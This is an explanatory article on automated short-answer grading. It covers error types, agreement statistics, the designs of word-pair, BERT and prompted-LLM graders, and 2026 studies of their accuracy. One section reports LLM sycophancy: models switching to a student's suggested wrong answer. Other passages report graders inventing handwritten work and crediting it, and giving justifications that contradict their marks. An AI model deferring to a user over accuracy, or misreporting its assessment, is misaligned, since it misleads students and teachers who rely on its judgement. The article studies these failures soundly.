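# Automated short-answer grading: how it errs and how students can handle wrong marks and feedback

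## Short-answer grading and its two kinds of error

Automated short-answer grading is the use of software to mark the content of answers that students write in their own words, from a phrase to a few sentences long. The software, called a short-answer grader, compares the student's text with a reference answer written by the teacher or with a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Many graders also explain the mark in a comment. Universities use them in homework systems and sometimes in exams. Graders can make two kinds of error, marking a wrong answer right or marking a right answer wrong. The two affect students differently, and students have more trouble noticing the first.

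### What counts as a short answer

A typical short answer is "because the muscles need more oxygen", written by a pupil who was asked why the heart beats faster during a run. *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning* (Haller, Aldea and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual criteria. The answer must draw on what the student knows and not be copied from the question. It is in ordinary language, around 50 words long and at most about 100. The marker judges the content and ignores the quality of the writing, and the question is narrow enough to limit what a sensible answer could be. Real answers are often much shorter, averaging 10 and 13 words in two of the public collections of marked answers that researchers use to test graders.

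A multiple-choice version of the heart question would have one correct option. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, observes that such a question needs expert judgement only when it is being written. After that, any person or machine that can read the ticked box can mark it. A one-word written answer is a little harder to mark. If the answer is "oxygen", someone must decide beforehand which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. If the question calls for a whole sentence, nobody can list all the acceptable answers in advance.

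Software that scores essays mostly judges spelling, grammar and coherence, and a human reader also weighs the argument. A short-answer grader should ignore all of these, because a misspelled, ungrammatical sentence about muscles and oxygen can still be right. It must instead recognise the same meaning in different words. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) describes two difficulties in doing so. A student can use the words of the reference answer but reverse the relation between them ("the muscles send more oxygen to the heart"), or can be right with hardly any of those words.

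Teachers accept this trouble because a written answer shows things that a ticked box cannot, such as a half-understood idea or a specific misconception. It also requires more of the student, who must generate the answer rather than recognize it, as Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues note in *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*.

Short answers take a long time to mark. In a course of 600 students, a homework sheet with ten short-answer questions produces 6,000 answers, which take 50 hours to mark at half a minute each. Desmarais and colleagues note that very large online courses hardly ever grade open questions for this reason. In *ALICE*, a collection of more than 16,000 marked answers from German science and mathematics lessons, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) give the two standard arguments for automation: it relieves teachers of tedious work, and it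 gets individual feedback to students while the feedback is still useful. Exam bodies also hope for more consistent marking. In England, though, Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates.

Fast grading also makes a new kind of practice possible. An introductory programming course at the University of Illinois sets Explain in Plain English questions, in which students describe in a sentence what a piece of code does. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, by Azad, Chen and colleagues, reports that teachers seldom set such questions because they create so much marking. With a grader in the homework system, students could try as many as they liked and have their answers marked immediately.

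### The mark, the feedback and the stakes

The mark is the verdict or score, and the written feedback explains it. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, by Li, Hsu and colleagues, shows an Illinois homework page that displayed the two separately. The page gave the grader's right-or-wrong mark, some example answers and, for harder code, a labelled diagram. The examples appeared whatever the mark was, so a student given a mistaken mark could see accurate material contradicting it a few lines below.

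Not every system works that way. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read an answer, apply a rubric and write comments. It can write new feedback for every answer, so the feedback can be wrong as well as the mark. Comments can't simply replace marks. Desmarais and colleagues argue that a grade, unlike prose, gives an unambiguous assessment, which a system needs to decide, for instance, whether a student is ready for the next level.

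How much a grading mistake matters depends on whether the work is formative, meant to help students learn, or summative, meant to give them a grade that counts. The Illinois course used its grader for both. Homework carried no penalty for wrong answers, so a student whose right answer was marked wrong lost a little time and tried again. On a midterm exam worth 10% of the final grade, the same mistake could lose the student credit, so Azad and colleagues later checked all 1,140 exam responses by hand and corrected the affected grades. A wrong answer marked right gives a student unearned credit on an exam, but on homework it can do more harm than the opposite error, because the student has no reason to look again and may keep the misunderstanding.

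Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Breakpoints in iterative development and interdisciplinary collaboration of AI-driven automated assessment*, reviewed 42 studies of automated grading tools and found that the research focused considerably more on summative assessment (grading) than on formative assessment.

### Four possible outcomes

When a grader can only mark answers "right" or "wrong", there are four possible outcomes, because the answer itself can be correct or incorrect. For example, a hypothetical Explain in Plain English question might ask students to describe code that counts the even numbers in a list.

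- True positive: a right answer that the grader marks right. The student writes "it counts how many even numbers are in the list" and gets the credit.
- False negative: a right answer that the grader marks wrong. The student writes "it tells you how many of the values can be halved without a remainder", which means the same thing, and gets nothing.
- False positive: a wrong answer that the grader marks right. The student writes "it adds up the even numbers in the list". The code counts them and never adds them, but the grader gives credit.
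- True negative: a wrong answer that the grader marks wrong. The student writes "it prints the list backwards" and gets nothing, correctly.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from medical testing and mislead people in the classroom. "Positive" means the answer was marked right, and "true" or "false" describes whether the mark was correct, not whether the answer was. A false positive is therefore a wrong answer marked right, which looks like good news but is bad for a student who wants to learn what the code does. A false negative is a right answer marked wrong.

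Each kind of error has its own rate, with its own denominator. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it marks wrong.

### An invented class of 1,000 answers

In this invented example, a class hands in 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The grader has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 15%.

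Ten per cent of the 600 right answers is 60, so there are 60 false negatives and 540 true positives. Fifteen per cent of the 400 wrong answers is also 60, which gives 60 false positives and 340 true negatives.

| | Grader marks right | Grader marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Answer is wrong | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of marks that are correct: (540 + 340) / 1,000 = 88%.

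That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that marked every answer right without reading any would be 60% accurate in this class. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the part of the agreement that chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains chance agreement as what would happen if each marker decided by tossing a coin, weighted to come up "right" as often as that marker really says "right". Here both the true marks and the grader's marks are "right" 60% of the time.

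- Both coins say "right": 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36
- Both coins say "wrong": 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16
- Chance agreement: 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that anyone could achieve:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that marks every answer correct scores 0 because its 60% accuracy equals the agreement expected by chance.

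Accuracy and kappa differ more when most answers are right or most are wrong. Zhao and Li had LLMs grade 996 answers to school science questions. GPT's marks matched the official right-or-wrong labels 84.5% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.589. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the answers were right, so marking everything wrong would have been about 75% accurate. Another model in the same test, Qianwen, was nearly as accurate at 83%, but it marked half of the right answers wrong. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so a grader can have high accuracy and still be harsh or lenient.

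The invented class is plausible. On the Illinois exam, Azad and colleagues measured 89% accuracy, a 12% false positive rate, a 9% false negative rate and a kappa of 0.74.

### Where the true mark comes from

These calculations depend on a person, or more often three people, deciding which answers are right. Azad and colleagues had two members of their team, both familiar with the course, score every exam answer without seeing the automated grader's mark. If the two agreed, their mark counted as correct, and if not, they discussed the answer with a third researcher until all three agreed. Li and colleagues also used two markers, with a third to break ties.

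The two markers on the Illinois exam reached a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their differences. About half the answers were right, so they disagreed on roughly one answer in twelve. The grader's 0.74 is best compared with 0.83 rather than with 1, since even experienced people marking the same answers did not agree perfectly. Some of a grader's "errors" are therefore on answers that two competent markers had disagreed about.

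Some "true" grades are even less reliable. Haller and colleagues describe a widely used set of computer science answers from a Texas university, which two assessors scored from 0 to 5 without clear rules. The true grade is the average of the two scores, so an answer that got a 3 and a 5 has a true grade of 4, which neither assessor gave. Rubrics help. In the ALICE project, expert markers tried them out in pilot rounds and the team reworded them in response. Even then, agreement depended on what the experts were judging. In chemistry, their kappa (a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones) was 0.86 for how well students used the scientific concepts, but 0.65 for skills such as reasoning.

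What counts as a correct answer depends on the grading standard. ALICE has three levels for how well an answer meets the question: incorrect, partially correct and correct. The Illinois homework grader gave no partial credit, and an answer had to be correct, unambiguous and at a high level of abstraction. An accurate line-by-line description of the code would fail the last requirement, so passing it would be a false positive in that course, though perhaps not in another.

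Williamson prefers the word "agreement" to "accuracy" for questions like these, because "accuracy" suits questions with one objectively correct mark. When several marks would be legitimate, an exam board can treat the senior examiner's mark as definitive, but that mark is still a judgement. Huang and colleagues caution that a grader's marks can match those of human markers without the grader responding to the same qualities in the answer.

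### What the student sees

Each student sees only their own mark, not the tables. In the invented class, 60 of the 600 students marked "right" gave a wrong answer, which is one in ten, and 60 of the 400 marked "wrong" gave a right answer, which is about one in seven.

Those odds depend on how hard the question is, even if the grader's two error rates stay the same. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 students can answer a harder question. The grader marks 180 of the 200 right answers right, along with 120 of the 800 wrong ones. Of the 300 students who see "right", 40% had a wrong answer, while only 20 of the 700 who see "wrong" had a right one. Overall accuracy falls only from 88% to 86%, but a "right" is much less trustworthy. Students can't tell, because they don't know how the rest of the class did.

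What should a student do with a mark that is probably, but not certainly, right?

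## How a grader reaches a mark and where it goes wrong

How far a student should trust a mark depends partly on how the software reached it. Most short-answer graders follow one of three designs. The simplest adds up points for particular words and pairs of words. Another uses a language model trained further on marked answers, often to compare a student's sentence with a reference answer. In the newest, an LLM grades by following written instructions. Each design has its typical misreadings, and some causes of error, such as an unclear rubric, can affect all three.

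### A classifier trained on word pairs

In *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP*, Fowler, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the Illinois grader for these questions, which they meant to use only until they had collected enough answers to train something more sophisticated. They kept it because it marked about as well as the course's teaching assistants.

The program first removes quotation marks from the student's answer, corrects the spelling, changes capitals to lower case and splits the text into words. It then checks the answer against a list of words and adjacent word pairs, which it has compiled for that one question by picking the most common ones in a set of marked answers. It records a 1 for each item that appears in the student's answer and a 0 for each that does not. From then on, the program works only with this row of ones and zeros.

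Each item also has a weight. The researchers supplied 500 to 600 answers per question that people had already marked, and a statistical method called logistic regression searched for the weights that best reproduced those marks. An item that appears mostly in right answers tends to get a positive weight, and one that appears mostly in wrong answers a negative weight. To mark a new answer, the program takes a starting value, adds the weights of all the items present, and converts the total *s* into a probability that the answer is right:

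p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where e is about 2.718

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The simplest rule is to mark an answer right if its probability is above 0.5, though a teacher can choose a different threshold.

An invented grader scores short answers about code that counts the even numbers in a list. It starts at −1.0 and adds 1.5 for the word "count" in any form, 1.2 for the word pair "even numbers", and 0.3 for the word pair "how many". All other words add nothing.

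| Student's answer | Total | Probability | Grader's mark | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Counts the even numbers in the list" | −1.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 | 0.85 | right | right |
| "Counts the list and returns the even numbers" | −1.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 | 0.85 | right | wrong |
| "Adds up the even numbers" | −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0.55 | right | wrong |
| "How many divide by two with no remainder" | −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7 | 0.33 | wrong | right |

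The first two answers get the same total because they contain the same items, although the second describes code that returns the even numbers themselves. The third passes narrowly. If enough students in the training set had made the third student's mistake, "adds" would have a negative weight. A weight of −1.5 would lower that answer's total to −1.3 and its probability to 0.21. The last student fully understands the code but uses almost none of the expected words.

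The real grader made errors of both kinds. One question had code that tests whether a number is even, and some students wrote "whether the variable is even or odd". A human marker accepts that as ordinary English. In the grader, "even" counted for the answer and "odd" counted against it, and the answer was often marked wrong. The grader also rejected "returns the largest variable" for code that finds the larger of two numbers. When the researchers changed "variable" to "number" in such answers, the grader accepted them all. Hardly any right answers in the training set contained the word "variable".

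Wrong answers passed when they had the right keywords but added mistaken information or put the words in an order that changed the meaning. A list of word pairs can't capture a mistake spanning three or more words if each word pair in the mistake also occurs in right answers.

With this design, a teacher can read the weights and see why an answer failed. *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (2024) contrasts this with graders built on neural networks, which include both of the other designs. Neural graders don't show which parts of an answer produced the mark, which frustrates teachers and students who want to learn from the mark.

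### A fine-tuned language model

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned about language from large amounts of text before anyone used it for marking. Fine-tuning continues that training on marked answers, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches the human marks as closely as possible. BERT has about 108 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

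BERT receives the student's answer, either alone or with a reference answer. It represents each word as a list of numbers and revises that list in 12 layers, using all the other words each time. Word order affects the result, and two different words can end up with similar numbers if people use them in similar ways. A small final stage turns BERT's summary of the whole text into a probability for each possible mark.

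Desmarais and colleagues use the reference answer more directly. Their program measures how similar the student's answer is to it. The teacher marks a few answers by hand, and the program works out from them which grade goes with which similarity. Suppose the teacher gives 9 out of 10 to an answer with a similarity of 0.9 and 4 out of 10 to one with a similarity of 0.6. On a straight line between the two, an answer with a similarity of 0.75 would get 6.5.

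*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) calls graders of this kind reference-based. Example-based graders instead learn from many marked answers to the same question and may never receive a reference answer. Reference-based graders need only a few marked answers but are typically much less accurate.

A reference-based grader tends to mismark answers that resemble the reference answer except on the point that matters. If the reference answer is "Counts the even numbers in the list", a measure of overall similarity can easily rate the wrong answer "Counts the odd numbers in the list" above the correct answer "how many divide by two with no remainder", because the wrong answer differs from the reference by only one word.

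Example-based graders have a different weakness. They learn what right answers to one particular question look like. Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025) demonstrated this in *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, in an experiment with three biology questions about a mutation that puts a "stop" signal in the middle of a gene. Students had to say how the mutation affects replication (copying the DNA), transcription (making RNA from it) and translation (making a protein from the RNA). The mutation affects only translation, because the protein ends too early.

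The researchers trained BERT on answers to the replication question and then the transcription question. They then tested it on the translation question without first training it on any marked answers to that question. It put only about 21% of the answers in the right category, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three categories. BERT had learned to associate "no effect" with a correct answer, but on the translation question "no effect" was the mistake. After training on translation answers from about 35 students, it reached 83%.

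Graders meant to work for any question have done badly for similar reasons. The Hechinger Report's *Proof points a smarter robo grader* describes a competition in which some contestants used BERT-style models to build a general grader for open-response questions. The best of these matched the human scores only half the time.

### An LLM that follows a prompt

A teacher can use an LLM to grade answers by writing a prompt, without training the model. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used fairly standard prompts. They first told the model that it was an expert in biology assessment. They then named one element to look for in the student's answer, such as a change in the rate or amount of energy production, and asked for a 1 if it was present and a 0 if not. Ten marked examples followed, five with the element and five without. An answer had to contain ten such elements, so the model received ten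 prompts for each answer.

Other systems put all the grading material into one prompt. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs mark programming exams. The prompts contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the student's code, and were up to about 22,000 characters long. The model returned a score and a written justification.

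To produce this output, an LLM calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, given all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces both the mark and the justification this way, and the two can be inconsistent. In two runs that gave many students zero, Habibullah and colleagues checked the zeros by hand and found that 20% of them in one run, and 43% in the other, came with a justification listing points the student had earned.

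LLMs have most trouble with answers that are partly right. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues tested this with two questions asking Israeli high-school students why smoking or anaemia makes exercise harder. An expert checked 304 answers for ten elements of a full answer, and the researchers counted how many elements each grader judged differently. On answers with four to seven of the elements, GPT-5.2 differed from the expert on between two and three, while a second human expert differed on no more than half an element on average at any of those levels. GPT-5.2 did well on answers at both extremes. On fully correct answers, it hardly ever differed from the expert and did better than a fine-tuned BERT model.

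A total score can hide errors of this kind. *TeachGrade* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics answer that a teacher gave 4 points out of 12. An LLM also gave it 4, but awarded one point too many for the differentiation and one too few for the conclusion. A student who saw only the total would have no reason to complain, but one who relied on the breakdown would wrongly think that the differentiation was fine and the conclusion was mistaken.

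### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Agarwal and colleagues found in December 2025 that the largest and newest model was not the best grader. Experts had marked 2,861 students' answers to the three questions about the mutation as correct, incomplete or incorrect. The researchers trained models on the answers from half the students, tested them on those from about a third, and used the rest to decide when to stop training. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each model put in the right category.

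| Model | Replication | Transcription | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91 | 91 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 94 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt only | 75 | 73 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 76 | 66 | 68 |

BERT beat GPT-4o on all three questions, by between 15 and 25 percentage points. When BERT had first been trained on the other two questions, its figure for translation rose to 87%. But the best results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an LLM older than GPT-4o, after the researchers fine-tuned it on the same answers. Without fine-tuning, it reached only 64% to 68%. The advantage therefore came from training on the marked answers, and BERT's small size mainly reduced the computing needed to train it.

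The comparison put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Their prompt included one sample answer for each category and no detailed rubric, so it gave little indication of how these experts separated "incomplete" from "incorrect" answers.

How well a grader works also depends on the kind of question. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared graders on 3,064 student answers to 17 questions. The graders ranged from a word-pair classifier to GPT-4 given a few examples, and most were 86% to 88% accurate. The most accurate was a simple classifier trained on the numbers an LLM uses to represent each answer. Fowler and colleagues had already suggested that simple methods do well here because a few technical words, such as "count" and "even", are good signs that a student has understood the code.

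Newer models are not clearly better at grading short science answers. In the biology test by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was no closer to the expert's grading than the older GPT-4o, and a BERT model fine-tuned on 669 students' answers was closer than either. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the prompted LLMs on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question, where it credited answers that contained none of the ten elements with between five and six on average. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, so the newer models might have done better with prompts written for them.

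Yan and colleagues found that an LLM can get much of the benefit without fine-tuning. They tested this on 3,829 exam answers from 12 tasks in subjects including physics and history. For each task, the LLM used 20 teacher-marked answers to write rules of the form "in this situation, give this much credit", and stored the marked steps for reference. When it graded a new answer, it looked up stored steps that were similar in content and about equally complete. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a measure of agreement with the teachers on both totals and steps rose from 68 to 81 out of 100. However, more than a third of the individual step marks still differed from the teacher's.

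The strongest results for 2026 models come from the programming exams. Habibullah and colleagues found that marks from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were at least as close to the average of two human graders' marks as the two graders' marks were to each other. The students were writing code, which is easier to check against a reference solution than a sentence about anaemia is.

### Vague and contradictory instructions

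A rubric that leaves room for interpretation produces errors in any design, because the people who mark the training answers have to interpret it too. It affects a prompted LLM more directly. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) tested Mixtral, an LLM that anyone can download, on 12 middle-school science questions, most of which had three levels. The general rubric for one question separated the levels by whether a pupil's model "fully" or "partially" identified the particles and their motion. The teachers' detailed rubric replaced those adverbs with rules that a marker could check one by one, such as that water and dye molecules move slowly in cold water and faster in hot.

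Without a detailed rubric, Mixtral gave the same level as the human markers about 34% of the time, roughly what guessing among three levels would achieve. With the teachers' detailed rubric, it matched them about 50% of the time. It did slightly better, at 55%, with a detailed rubric it had written itself after reading the teachers' general rubric for the question and their detailed rubrics for other questions. Mixtral is far behind current models and all three figures are low, but they show how much grading can depend on a few lines of instructions.

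A teacher can also spoil a good rubric by adding instructions that conflict with it. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble to a prompt that otherwise worked well, telling the model to be a harsh marker. It included the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", although the rubric awarded partial credit. On an exam with 570 students, 14 of the 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) were each off by an average of 8 points or more out of 35. Three gave almost everyone zero. The best commercial models became somewhat harsher but still worked.

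Contradictory instructions may not be why the models failed. When the researchers removed the part of the prompt that broke the marks down by item, which should have reduced the conflict, the models did worse. The researchers leave the mechanism open. On a second exam, from another course, the same preamble made ten of the models worse and seven better, because most of them had already been too generous. A teacher who tries a new instruction on one exam can't assume it will have the same effect on the next.

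### Unrepresentative training answers

A grader that learns from examples does badly on answers unlike those examples. Before any student had used their system for grading explanations of code, Fowler and colleagues asked course staff and senior students to write training answers, two right and two plausibly wrong for each question. A grader trained on these was less accurate than one trained on the same number of real homework answers. Experienced programmers were only partly able to imagine how beginners would explain code. With real answers, accuracy levelled off after about 350 per question. Other subjects can need many more. Pearson, which has sold automated scoring since 1998, told The Hechinger Report that it takes at least 2,000 to 5,000 human scores per question.

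Some kinds of wrong answer may be rare in the training set even when the set is large. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, 451 of the 1,430 training answers about transcription were incorrect, compared with 180 of those about translation. The researchers trained two versions of BERT for each question. Both versions marked 3 of the 302 incorrect test answers about transcription as correct. For translation, both marked 26 of 134 as correct, or about one in five. The shortage of wrong examples is probably part of the reason. The correct answer to the translation question also describes an effect, so many wrong answers resemble it.

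More data would not remove the problem entirely. Most students' answers are unique, and a student can express the same idea in wording that no earlier student used. Some training marks are also wrong. When an expert reviewed the answers on which BERT and the original human mark differed, the expert judged the human mark wrong in about 10% of cases.

### Misread handwriting

In mathematics and physics, students often upload photos of handwritten work, so the grader has to read the work before marking it. Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested three LLMs on five questions from two university courses. Each model received the photo, the question and the instructor's rubric, and had to transcribe and mark the work in one go. Wherever a model's mark on a rubric item differed from the instructor's own mark, the researchers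 checked the output to see whether the model had misread the page or misapplied the rubric.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. Misreading caused 87% of its errors. It did better in the course where students worked in groups on an extra-credit activity than in the one where they took midterm exams and photographed their scratch paper with a document camera. Some of those photos were blurred or rotated. A human marker could often guess what a blurred line said, but the models often left it out or got it wrong.

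The models sometimes also transcribed text that was not there. From one sideways photo, a model produced a complete and correct calculation that the student had not written, and gave credit for it. The invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution, possibly because that solution was in the prompt. Such errors help explain why Gemini 3 Flash gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it withheld deserved credit.

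Misapplied rubrics were a bigger problem for the GPT models. One question asked for the error in an approximate solution without saying which quantity to subtract from which, so the rubric accepted either sign. GPT-5.1 still sometimes rejected the answer with the opposite sign.

### Surface cues in place of reasoning

A student who writes "temperature" and "particles" in a sentence about heat may understand how they are connected or may just remember that both words came up in class. Wu and colleagues studied whether an LLM can tell the difference. They asked Mixtral to write its own detailed rubric for each of the 12 questions, assuming the rubric would show the criteria the model uses to grade. A program then compared Mixtral's rules with the teachers'.

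When Mixtral was given teachers' rubrics for other questions, about 69% of the rules it wrote matched one of the teachers' rules. When it was also given up to five marked student answers, only 33% did. Many of the new rules just named a topic. One was "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", which leaves out whether the molecules speed up. The marked answers had apparently led Mixtral to base its rules on words that good answers had in common.

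Xiaoming Zhai, who led the research, calls this "over-inferring" in a University of Georgia account. If a student mentions a rise in temperature, the LLM infers that the student also knows the particles move faster, which a teacher could not conclude from that alone.

However, Mixtral's marks hardly changed. Its accuracy was 49% without the marked answers and 48% with them. Wu and colleagues note that students who use the right keywords usually have the right explanation, so a grader that relies on keywords can look about as accurate as one that follows the reasoning. The keyword grader makes its errors on students who know the vocabulary but not the explanation, and those students most need to hear that they are wrong.

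The evidence is indirect in two ways. The program that compared the rules sometimes counted a rule as wrong when it stated the teacher's idea in reverse, for example that cold particles slow down rather than that hot ones speed up. And a model that writes a poor rubric when asked may not use that rubric to mark. The result also seems to conflict with that of Yan and colleagues, whose LLM improved after seeing 20 marked answers. One difference is that their method made the model compare answers that had earned more and less credit, often step by step, and write down when a teacher gives credit, while Mixtral saw only whole answers with a level attached.

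Style is another surface cue. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two LLMs gave essays lower scores when the wording was informal or sounded non-native. They did not do this in mathematics or programming, where "u gotta take away 5" earned as much as "subtract 5 from both sides". But they gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers whatever the wording, so the test could hardly have detected a bias there. The study doesn't settle how much style affects short answers in history or biology, which fall somewhere between an equation and an essay.

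Because graders respond to surface features, students can word answers to fool them. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues note that even graders trained on many marked answers can be fooled this way. Wu and colleagues worry that students who discover a grader's shortcuts will supply the keywords without the explanation, which would also make the feedback useless to them. On the Illinois homework, where wrong answers carried no penalty, some students typed junk to make the system show its example answers. The team then added a filter that hid the examples unless the student had made a real attempt.

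### Deference to the student's suggestion

LLMs also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) measured this with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including high-school and college courses. He put each question to five OpenAI models in five ways. In one, the student only asked for the right answer. In the others, the student first suggested an answer, as in "Is it distance decay?", or said they were torn between two. Only some of these suggestions included the right answer.

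The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, lost up to 15 percentage points of accuracy when the student mentioned only wrong answers and gained about as much when the student mentioned the right one. It switched to the student's suggestion on 19% of questions, compared with about 6% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for GPT-4o, which are larger. In one example, the probability GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option fell from 64% to 1% after the student suggested a different one.

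Arvin's models answered questions without a rubric or reference answer, whereas a grader usually has one or the other. His results apply most directly to a student who pastes an answer into a chatbot and asks whether it is right. The student's answer then acts as the suggestion, so a chatbot that defers to it will mark a wrong answer as right. Its judgment is therefore more reliable when the student is already right than when the student needs correcting.

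### Different marks on repeated runs

A word-pair classifier gives the same sentence the same mark every time, and a fine-tuned BERT normally does too. An LLM may give it different marks, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Agarwal and colleagues ran their LLMs at three temperatures, and the average accuracy changed by no more than about three points. That is reassuring for the class as a whole, but an individual student's marks may still vary between runs. If six marks change from right to wrong and six others change from wrong to right, the average stays the same.

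Some researchers run the grader several times and take the majority verdict, as Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did with three runs for every element of every answer. This works best when the runs usually agree. If an LLM marks a particular answer right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will mark it right about 97% of the time. If the LLM marks it right only 60% of the time, the majority will do so about 65% of the time. Two students who wrote the same sentence would then still have a good chance of getting different marks.

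## How often automated marks are wrong

In tests from 2026, agreement between automated and human marks ranged from near-perfect to little better than chance. The subject, the kind of question, the model and the prompt all affect the result. The choice of human marks for comparison matters too, because human markers disagree with each other, and several studies did not measure by how much. Models change within months, so a figure for one version is a poor guide to the next.

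### Tests of short answers and exams in 2026

One of the best results comes from a small test in November. For *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Students wrote their answers by hand in a mix of Arabic and English, and the questions ranged from multiple choice to drawings and short arguments. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, also marked 20 of the papers. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in step. Correlation doesn't show whether marks are consistently too high or too low, so the average error matters too. It was 0.85 marks out of 20, mostly because the model gave higher marks than the teacher, by 0.68 on average. No second person marked the papers, so we don't know how much two teachers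 would have differed.

Zhao and Li's test on school science answers, from September, covered GPT, Qianwen and DeepSeek. The researchers do not say which versions they used. By the official labels, 250 of the 996 answers were right and 746 were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 84.5% | 77 (31%) | 77 (10%) |
| DeepSeek | 84.0% | 73 (29%) | 86 (12%) |
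| Qianwen | 83.0% | 125 (50%) | 44 (6%) |

Most of the answers were wrong, as with the harder question in the invented class, so even low false positive rates produced many undeserved passes. GPT marked 250 answers right, but 77 of them (31%) were wrong. The share was 33% for DeepSeek and 26% for Qianwen, the strictest. Marks of "wrong" were more reliable, with 10% to 15% mistaken. Many of the undeserved passes probably went to incomplete answers. The pass mark was 3 out of 4, and incomplete answers scored about 2.5 on average, compared with 3.1 for right answers.

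Automated marks were much less accurate on mathematics questions with partial credit. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six models on a seven-question discrete mathematics exam that 28 students had taken. Each model marked the exam once with a strict prompt, which demanded complete justification, and once with a lenient prompt, which gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking did best, using the lenient prompt, but they matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers. Both were off by about 1.9 points per question, where the gap between the highest and lowest human marks ranged from four to ten points. For the whole exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 8 points on average, although the best and worst students were only about 30 points apart.

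The strict prompt made all six models less accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the total by 18 points. But the models did not always rank the students better with the lenient prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 when it marked more generously.

The set-up may explain some of the errors. The researchers used the companies' chat interfaces, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unacceptable results until they split the dataset into three parts. An exact match on 22% of answers is low, but two teachers marking proofs out of ten would not always agree either, and the researchers had no second set of human marks for comparison.

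Human markers can agree very closely on technical work. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), human markers of 1,200 exam answers reached an intraclass correlation of 0.949, a measure similar to ordinary correlation that also falls when one marker is harsher than another. All the LLMs tested fell short of this, but a structured rubric brought each one closer to the human marks.

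The largest test had the most favourable results for the software. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

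| Subject | Answers | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (essays) | 899 | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 6,013 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 25,622 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with two examiners more than they agree with each other because its mark can fall between theirs. If one examiner gives 3 marks and the other gives 5, a model that gives 4 is one mark away from each, while the examiners are two marks apart.

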